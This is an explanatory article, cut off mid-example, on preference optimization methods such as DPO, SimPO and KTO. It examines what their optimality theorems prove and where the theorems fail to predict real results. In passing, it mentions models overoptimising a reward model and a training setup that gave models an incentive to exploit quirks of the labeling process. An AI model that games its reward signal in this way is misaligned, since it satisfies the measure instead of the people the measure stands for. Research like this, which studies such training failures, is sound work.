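# The track record of optimality proofs in preference optimization papers

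## What is preference optimization, and what kinds of theorem come with it?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. A person, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. This stage usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given responses. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

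*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO. It supported the method with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters and with proofs about the loss that DPO minimises. Many later papers also pair a theorem about a new loss with a table of scores. These are different kinds of evidence, and readers can easily trust the scores too much because the theorem is certain.

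DPO is still in ordinary use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes it as the fourth of five post-training stages, after reinforcement learning. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Japanese and English models trained with SFT and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. *Jais 2* (2026) reports using DPO on an Arabic-centred family and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier open-weight models with a DPO stage.

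### How comparisons become a reward

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced its InstructGPT models. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so any model of their preferences has to account for a good deal of disagreement. Labelers often rate their preferences on a scale (an early Anthropic interface had eight points), but Lambert notes that developers still reduced the answer to a binary label before training.

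Human labels are expensive, and a strong model now judges the responses for most of the popular datasets. The Jais 2 team curated over 200,000 pairs this way. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. However the pairs are labeled, the result is a list of triples, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing").

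Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these triples in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. They need some assumption to connect these numbers to people's choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

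The left side is the probability that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%; a difference of 0.405 gives 60%. This assumption constrains more than the order of preferences. If 60% of people prefer *a* to *b*, and 60% prefer *b* to *c*, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so about 69% must prefer *a* to *c*. Any other figure contradicts the model. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices.

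In the second step, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### The objective and its exact solution

For the mathematics, the language model is a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses $y$ for each prompt $x$. A policy that chased reward alone would drift toward text on which the reward model is unreliable. RLHF therefore penalises departure from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The measure of departure is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The full objective is

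$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work and derive in an appendix. Put both terms under one average over $y$, divide by $-\beta$, and the maximisation becomes a minimisation:

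$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The last expression would be a KL divergence if its denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not sum to 1 over all responses. Call their sum $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divide the denominator by it, and subtract $\log Z(x)$ to compensate. The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts, with

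$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL term matters. By Gibbs' inequality, that term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. A response with zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ therefore stays at zero, whatever its reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while a small $\beta$ concentrates it on the highest-reward responses.

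The formula is exact, but computing it directly is infeasible because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around $10^{470}$ responses of just 100 tokens.

### How DPO removes the reward model

The trick in DPO is to read the solution backwards. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which the optimal policy changes a response's probability. Then take logarithms and solve for the reward:

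$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same number in both. It cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^*(x,y_1) - \beta \log \rho^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

People's preferences now depend on the optimal policy and the reference policy, with no separate reward. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, so that the ratio becomes $\rho_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, take the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices exactly as for a reward model, and the outcome is the DPO loss:

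$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and under the reference model. Training requires no sampling from the model and no reinforcement learning. The gradient pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, more strongly for pairs that the current policy orders wrongly relative to the reference.

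This loss is a negative log-likelihood, so with unlimited comparisons it is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one for every pair. If people really follow a Bradley–Terry model with reward $r$, then at the minimum every difference of log-ratios equals the corresponding difference in $r/\beta$. Only $\pi^*$ has that property, so minimising the loss leads to $\pi^*$. This argument requires the probabilities to match for every pair, but the loss has no term for responses that never appear in the data.

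### A worked example

Dividing $\pi^*(a \mid x)$ by $\pi^*(b \mid x)$ makes $Z(x)$ cancel once more. If a share $p$ of people prefer *a* to *b*, the Bradley–Terry model gives $r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and so

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem for both RLHF and DPO, assuming true preference proportions, Bradley–Terry preferences and perfect optimization.

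If 60% of people prefer *a* to *b*, the optimum multiplies the reference odds of *a* over *b* by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the optimal policy's probability of *a* as a percentage, counting only *a* and *b*, for the four values of β that Rafailov and colleagues tried in one of their experiments. It covers two reference policies, one that gives *a* and *b* equal probability and one that makes *b* a hundred times as likely as *a*.

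| β | Reference odds multiplied by | Share of *a*, reference odds 1:1 | Share of *a*, reference odds 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.08 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 97% |

At β = 1 with even reference odds, the policy reproduces the 60/40 split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this match requires both β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, and that no real language model meets the second condition. At β = 0.1, the split becomes 98 to 2. This is a realistic setting, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training with it. A 98 to 2 split seems fine if *a* is the more accurate answer to a factual question, but less so if the 40% hold a legitimate minority opinion.

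The last column shows that at β = 0.1 the perfectly optimised policy still produces *b* more often than *a*, although most people prefer *a*. Such lopsided reference odds are not unusual. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model's relative probability for one of the two was usually close to 0 or 1. They suspect that length is the cause, since a response's probability shrinks with every additional token. So "optimal" here means optimal for a stated trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference, and the optimal policy can still favour the response that most people like less.

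### Five kinds of theorem

The theorems in this literature fall into five kinds.

- A representation theorem is about expressive power: every reward function in some class corresponds to a policy that the method could in principle learn.
- An invariance theorem is about irrelevant changes: altering the reward in a way that leaves preferences alone also leaves the optimal policy alone.
- A unique-global-optimum theorem is about the loss: exactly one policy minimises it.
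- A consistency theorem is about the limit: driving the training loss to its minimum also drives the error one cares about to its minimum.
- A convergence or regret bound is about rates: after a given number of comparisons or training steps, the shortfall from the optimum is at most a stated amount.

The first two kinds of theorem appear in the DPO paper. Its Theorem 1 is a representation result, which shows that writing rewards as policy log-ratios excludes no Bradley–Terry preferences. Its two lemmas show that rewards differing by an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences, because $f(x)$ drops out of every difference, and the same optimal policy, because $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$. The InstructGPT team relied on the result about preferences when they shifted their reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero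 on average. These results show that DPO can express the rewards it needs to and doesn't depend on an arbitrary offset, but they don't establish whether training finds a good policy.

The Gibbs' inequality step above proves that the RLHF objective has a unique optimum, and there are uniqueness theorems for other losses too, such as the squared loss of IPO. Uniqueness means that any two training runs that reach the minimum end with the same policy, though that policy could still be bad.

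Consistency connects the loss to something a user might want. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define an accuracy $P$: how often the policy, compared with the reference, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Using standard results on logistic loss, they show that for any predictor $f$ with loss $\mathcal{L}(f)$,

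$$P^* - P(f) \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^*}$$

where the starred quantities are the best achievable. The square root makes this a loose guarantee. An excess loss of 0.01 permits an accuracy shortfall of up to 14 percentage points, and a guarantee of one point requires an excess loss of 0.00005. The best loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ also ranges over arbitrary functions of a prompt and two responses, whereas DPO can use only differences of scores, so with some preferences DPO cannot drive the excess to zero.

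Regret bounds, which limit how much reward a policy gives up relative to the best one, look closest to a practical guarantee. They usually depend on coverage, meaning how well the training responses include those that a good policy would produce. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) summarises one such result by Song and colleagues. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset, such as DPO, need that dataset to cover the responses of every policy under consideration, while online reinforcement learning, which samples from the model as it trains, needs coverage only for the optimal policy.

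### From a theorem to a better model

All five kinds of theorem concern policies and losses as mathematical objects. Showing that a method produces better models takes several steps beyond a correct proof, and each can fail even if the theorem is true.

The objective has to be the right one, including the Bradley–Terry assumption and the choice to trade reward against KL divergence at the rate β. In the 1:100 column, that trade-off was enough to rank the less popular response first.

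Most of these theorems assume effectively unlimited data, because they describe the population minimizer, the policy with the lowest loss given endless comparisons. The Jais 2 team had somewhat over 200,000 pairs, and the Index SLM team had somewhat over 100,000. Worse, the formula for the odds needs the true share $p$, and Chen and colleagues observe that the vast majority of datasets come from a single rater or release only the majority verdict. A single vote, taken at face value, looks like $p = 1$, for which the optimal odds are infinite.

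The network has to be expressive enough. The derivation of $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can give each response any probability, as if it had a separate free parameter for every prompt and response (a tabular policy). A real network shares its parameters across all prompts, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Wills and colleagues prove that adding capacity can remove the error caused by a limited score model, but not the error caused by preferences that no reward function fits.

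The theorems assume that training reaches the minimum. In practice, developers stop early. The Index SLM team ran a single pass over its pairs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all its comparisons together, a single pass was enough to overfit the reward model. This link therefore conflicts with the one about data, because full optimization on a finite dataset can make the model worse.

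The evaluation also has to measure what matters. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, the researchers hired labelers through Scale AI both to produce the training comparisons and to judge the finished models. They called this "perilous". A good result showed that the reward model and policy had fitted those labelers' judgments, but not that the judgments captured what the researchers cared about, and the training gave the models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process.

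## What does DPO's equivalence theorem prove?

DPO trains a policy and treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can fit any preferences that a reward model can fit, provided that the policy can take any values. This needs proof because a reward network can output any number for any response, while a policy's probabilities have to sum to 1. The proof is short and correct, and it also works, almost word for word, for losses that compete with DPO.

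### Two lemmas about equivalent rewards

Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, meaning $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. For example, adding three points to the reward for every answer to one question, and nothing for answers to another, produces an equivalent reward function.

Lemma 1 is that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences. This is immediate under the Bradley–Terry model, where preferences depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so $f(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove the lemma for the more general Plackett–Luce model, which covers rankings of any number of responses. In that model, people pick their top response with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, then repeat the process with the remaining responses. At every step, $e^{f(x)}$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the choice probability,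 so it cancels.

Lemma 2: equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Substituting $r'$ into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi_{r'}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{f(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\, e^{f(x)/\beta}} = \pi_r(y \mid x)$$

Lemma 1 implies that comparisons cannot identify the true reward, since no amount of data can distinguish $r$ from $r + f$. Lemma 2 shows that this ambiguity does not matter if the goal is only to find the optimal policy.

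### Theorem 1 and its proof

Suppose that $\beta > 0$ and that $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > 0$ for every prompt and response. Then every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is a probability distribution. (In the DPO paper, Theorem 1 covers existence, and a proposition in the appendix covers uniqueness.)

To prove existence, take any reward $r$ and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the normalising sum from the formula for the optimal policy. This amount depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is equivalent to $r$. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy shows that it has the right form:

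$$r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The proof of uniqueness starts with two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that give rewards in the same class. Their log-ratios, scaled by $\beta$, differ by some $f(x)$, so $\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Each policy sums to 1 over all responses, so summing both sides gives $e^{f(x)/\beta} = 1$. Therefore $f(x) = 0$ and the two policies are identical.

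The theorem describes a change of coordinates between rewards and probability distributions, which is less surprising once we count the free numbers in each. For a prompt with $n$ possible responses, a reward consists of $n$ numbers, but only $n-1$ are free if we ignore shifts that add the same constant to all of them. A probability distribution over the responses also has $n-1$ free numbers, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

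As an example, take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", with three possible responses and β = 1.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $r$ | $r + 3$ | Optimal policy | $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 50% | 0 | 3 | 26% | −0.64 |
| "I'm not sure" | 30% | 0.69 | 3.69 | 32% | 0.05 |
| "Canberra" | 20% | 1.39 | 4.39 | 42% | 0.74 |

For the reward $r$, $Z = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.9$, and the last column is $r - \log 1.9$, where $\log 1.9 \approx 0.64$. Adding 3 to the reward makes $Z$ about 20 times larger but doesn't change the optimal policy. All three versions of the reward imply that 80% of people prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney".

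### What the theorem rules out

The theorem excludes some choices of reward, such as $\beta\,\pi(y \mid x)$, which omits the logarithm. Unlike DPO's log-ratio, which is unbounded, this reward lies between 0 and β. At β = 1, the rewards of two responses could therefore never differ by more than 1, and the method could not represent a preference stronger than 73%.

The assumption that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is positive is weak, because a language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability. The assumption of an unrestricted (tabular) policy is much stronger, and without it DPO and RLHF can produce different policies.

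The proof doesn't assume that the reference model is sensible. Suppose that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives "Sydney" 98% and the other two responses 1% each. With the same rewards, the optimal policy answers "Sydney" 94% of the time. Its log-ratios still reproduce the 80% and every other preference proportion exactly, and it satisfies the theorem as well as the policy in the table does.

### The same theorem without a reference policy

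Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, remove the reference altogether. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a maximum-entropy objective. Its optimum is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which rearranges to $r = \beta \log \pi + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term cancels from comparisons as it does in DPO, and leaves the loss

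$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Liu and colleagues then prove counterparts of Lemma 2 and Theorem 1 by the same steps. In the Australian example, the reference-free optimum is 14% "Sydney", 29% "I'm not sure" and 57% "Canberra".

The proofs carry over so easily because, for a finite set of responses, having no reference is the same as having a uniform one. A uniform reference is a strange choice for text because long strings vastly outnumber short ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution over all strings up to some maximum length puts 99.998% of its probability on strings of exactly that length. If every response had the same reward, the optimal policy would almost always produce random tokens until it reached the maximum length.

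So the same theorem applies to both losses, but they have different optima. Liu and colleagues also compared them in practice by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses scored by GPT-4. They varied both β and the reference. They report length-corrected results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with GPT-4's own.

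| Reference in the loss | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before preference training | – | 7.57 |
| None (maximum entropy) | 100 | 12.84 |
| Starting model's probability of the response without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.01 | 15.37 |
| Starting model (standard DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1 | 20.25 |

Each score is the best over several values of β and comes from one automated judge, so small gaps mean little. The spread from 12.84 to 20.25 is harder to dismiss, and the theorem can't explain it because the theorem applies equally to all five losses. The theorem also applies at every positive β, including 0.005, but Liu and colleagues' Tulu 2 model degenerated when they trained it with standard DPO at that value. The reference-free model's responses were about twice as long as the standard DPO model's, which is at least consistent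 with the point about uniform references.

### A version for individual tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, while DPO's derivation treats a whole response as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, redo the derivation with a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ for each token $a_t$, given the text so far $s_t$. A response's reward is the sum over its tokens. More rewards now count as equivalent. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, and set

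$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This is potential-based reward shaping, a standard device in reinforcement learning. Summing over a response cancels the intermediate values of $\Phi$ and leaves its value at the end minus its value at the prompt. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every response, only a prompt-dependent shift remains, and Lemma 1 applies. The token-level theorem then shows that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$.

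This means that DPO can represent any token-level reward up to shaping, but shaping can move credit from one token to another. Suppose a two-token response earns 0 for its first token and 2 for its second. Setting $\Phi = 2$ after the first token changes these rewards to 2 and 0, and subtracts 2 from the reward of any other possible second token. Comparisons of complete responses cannot distinguish the two assignments, so only experiments can show whether DPO's token scores match the credit a reader would assign.

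Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues report encouraging results from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The model's token scores identified the two errors and barely changed elsewhere. They present this as a qualitative result that needs testing at larger scale.

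The theorem also implies that, for an optimal policy, searching for the most probable continuation is the same as searching for the one with the highest total reward, net of the KL penalty. When Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used beam search to keep five candidate continuations instead of one, GPT-4 preferred the summaries 10–15% more often. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. This decline under a more thorough search suggests that the reward the policy had learned was flawed.

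They also use the sum-to-one condition to explain why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO. Averaged over responses from the reference, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is never positive (it is −0.16 in the Australian example). Developers often run SFT on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble what the reference produces, and their probability should fall on average as the policy moves away from the reference.

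According to the paper, whether DPO performs better than fitting a reward and then optimising it "remains largely an open or empirical question."

### The maximum-entropy account of SimPO

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, is a reference-free method that lacked a derivation like DPO's. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, set out to supply one. They start from the maximum-entropy objective and reach the reference-free loss above. Getting from there to SimPO takes two changes. First divide each log-probability by the response's length $|y|$, which gives the average per token, $\bar\ell_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/|y|$. Then subtract a fixed margin $\gamma$ from the scaled difference:

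$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \bar\ell_\theta(x,y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Çağatan and Akgün say that neither change follows from the maximum-entropy derivation, and call them "post-hoc empirical modifications". They also write that SimPO inherits guarantees analogous to DPO's, including consistency. This is right for the loss without the modifications. Each modification needs its own check, and the results differ.

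Dividing by length preserves the representation result. For any reward $r$, we can define $\pi(y \mid x) = e^{|y|(r(x,y) - c(x))/\beta}$. For a finite set of responses, exactly one value of $c(x)$ makes these probabilities sum to 1, so each class still contains exactly one reward of SimPO's form. However, the resulting policy is not the maximum-entropy optimum for $r$, so the objective that was supposed to justify the method no longer does.

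The margin is a bigger problem for the DPO-style guarantee. If 60% of people prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is 0.41. With $\gamma = 1$ and unlimited data, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.73, which corresponds to a 68% preference under Bradley–Terry. The guarantee therefore fails, because perfect optimization no longer recovers the preferences in the data. The margin may still be worthwhile in practice.

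Çağatan and Akgün then asked whether the maximum-entropy objective works online, where the model generates new responses and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, adding the entropy bonus (divided by length) to the reward. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. The main risk in this setting is overoptimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the summaries get worse.

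At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models of all three sizes overoptimised, whatever the size of the entropy bonus. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model was stable and beat its SFT starting point, but it did about as well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its starting point, although it was stable at 10⁻⁶ when trained with a KL penalty. Penalising entropy instead of rewarding it prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

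Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards the policy for making its own responses improbable, without pulling it toward any reference. They ran each setting once, on a single task, so the middle-sized model's unexpectedly poor result, the worst of all the sizes, could be noise. The contrast between the KL penalty and the entropy bonus is large and fairly consistent, though. Both objectives have the same kind of closed-form optimum and the same representation theorem, but these don't describe how a policy behaves on the way to the optimum. Çağatan and Akgün suspect that SimPO works offline because the fixed dataset and the margin stabilise it, and neither of these comes from the derivation.

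### KTO's objection that equivalent rewards can differ in value

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) accept the lemmas but question whether preserving preferences is enough. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. It draws on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point $z_0$. The value of a response with reward $r$ is $\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$, which equals 0.5 when the response is neither a gain nor a loss.

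Their Theorem 4.2 shows that equivalent rewards can have different distributions of value if $z_0$ stays fixed, because the logistic function is strictly increasing. In the Australian example, with β = 1 and $z_0 = 0.69$, the three responses have values of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67. Adding 3 to every reward raises these to 0.91, 0.95 and 0.98. "Sydney" goes from a loss to a large gain, although no preference has changed.

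This argument depends on keeping the reference point $z_0$ fixed. But the paper's general definition makes $z_0$ an average reward over some distribution of responses. Under that definition, adding 3 to every reward also adds 3 to $z_0$, so the values don't change.

A fixed reference point is plausible. Someone with high expectations might find every response to a prompt disappointing, and comparisons among those responses would never reveal that. But KTO can't represent this either. Its reward is also a log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so by the uniqueness proof above it can express only one member of each class. When Ethayarajh and colleagues converted preference pairs for KTO, they also labelled every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable, which discards any information about whether both were good or both were bad. Because neither method can represent a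 fixed reference point, it seems doubtful that the theorem helps explain, as they suggest it might, why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4.

### KTO's objection that DPO can favour the minority

Theorem 4.3 in the same paper concerns a divided vote. Suppose that a share $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$ of people prefer *a* to *b*. DPO's optimal policy still gives *b* the higher probability whenever

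$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} > \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is correct and follows from the odds formula for the optimal policy. The earlier example with reference odds of 1:100 was such a case at β = 0.1. At that β, a 51% majority can overcome reference odds of only 1.5 to 1 against its answer, while a 70% majority can overcome odds of about 4,800 to 1.

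For KTO, the theorem mainly states that each update makes *a* more likely relative to *b*, assuming equal weights on desirable and undesirable responses. That holds because Ethayarajh and colleagues treat $z_0$ as a constant when they compute gradients, so the loss always falls as the log-ratio of *a* rises and that of *b* falls. Their appendix has a stronger version, in which the optimal KTO policy always produces *a*. This version fails if $z_0$ varies with the policy, as it should, since they define it as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference. With $p = 0.6$, reference odds of 1:100, β = 0.5, and *a* and *b* as the only responses, a policy that always produces *a* has a KTO loss of 0.900, while one that produces it 74% of the time has a loss of 0.887. The majority's answer is still the more likely one, as it always is with two responses.

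A defender of DPO could reply that the theorem compares DPO's optimum with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO's updates also make *a* more likely relative to *b* until the policy reaches its optimum. The policy stops there because the objective penalises departure from the reference, and RLHF has the same optimum. The complaint is therefore about the KL penalty, which a developer can weaken. With a 60% majority and reference odds of 1:100, any β below 0.088 makes *a* more likely than *b* at the optimum.

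It is also unclear whether a policy should favor the majority's choice as strongly as KTO does. When $z_0$ is treated as a constant, KTO's updates push the policy toward always producing *a*, even when the vote is 51 to 49. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that resolving disagreements this way "does not comport with many theories of fairness".

The defence is weakest when the reference odds carry no useful information. If the reference model favours *b* only because *b* is shorter, for example, there is little reason to preserve that bias in the trained policy. The gap between reward and probability can be large in practice. When Liu and colleagues trained their Mistral model with DPO at β = 0.1, its implied reward ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy gave the better response the higher probability in only about half of the pairs.

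## Do DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same policy?

DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same policy if the policy can assign any probability to any response, people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and both methods have unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Real language models don't meet the first condition. They have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so many distributions don't correspond to any choice of weights.

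A target is realizable if the model class can represent it exactly. If it can't, the model is misspecified. RLHF involves two model classes, the rewards that the reward model can express and the policies that the language model can express. DPO uses only the policy class. When $\pi^*$ is not realizable, each method can only approximate it, and the two approximations can differ even with unlimited data.

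### DPO fits the most common pairs best

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out which approximation DPO settles for. Suppose that the dataset has $n_{ij}$ comparisons of responses $i$ and $j$, that a share $p_{ij}$ of people prefer $i$, and that the policy's implied reward predicts a share $q_{ij}$. The expected DPO loss from this pair is

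$$n_{ij}\big[-p_{ij}\log q_{ij} - (1-p_{ij})\log(1-q_{ij})\big] = n_{ij}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{ij}\,\|\,q_{ij}) + H(p_{ij})\big]$$

The entropy $H(p_{ij})$ measures how divided the vote is and does not depend on the policy, so DPO minimises the sum of $n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{ij}\,\|\,q_{ij})$ over all pairs. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection. The true reward is a point, the rewards that the policy class can express form a surface, and DPO finds the closest point on the surface. If the true reward lies on the surface, every KL term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO must predict some pairs badly to predict others well, and the counts determine which pairs it predicts badly.

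Their small example shows how badly this can go. There is one prompt with three responses, which have rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middling) and 0 (worst). The policy has a single parameter θ:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{best}) \propto e^{-\theta}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{middling}) \propto e^{\theta}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{worst}) \propto 1$$

The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. It can't make both good responses more likely relative to the worst one, because any change in θ that raises one good response's likelihood relative to the worst lowers the other's.

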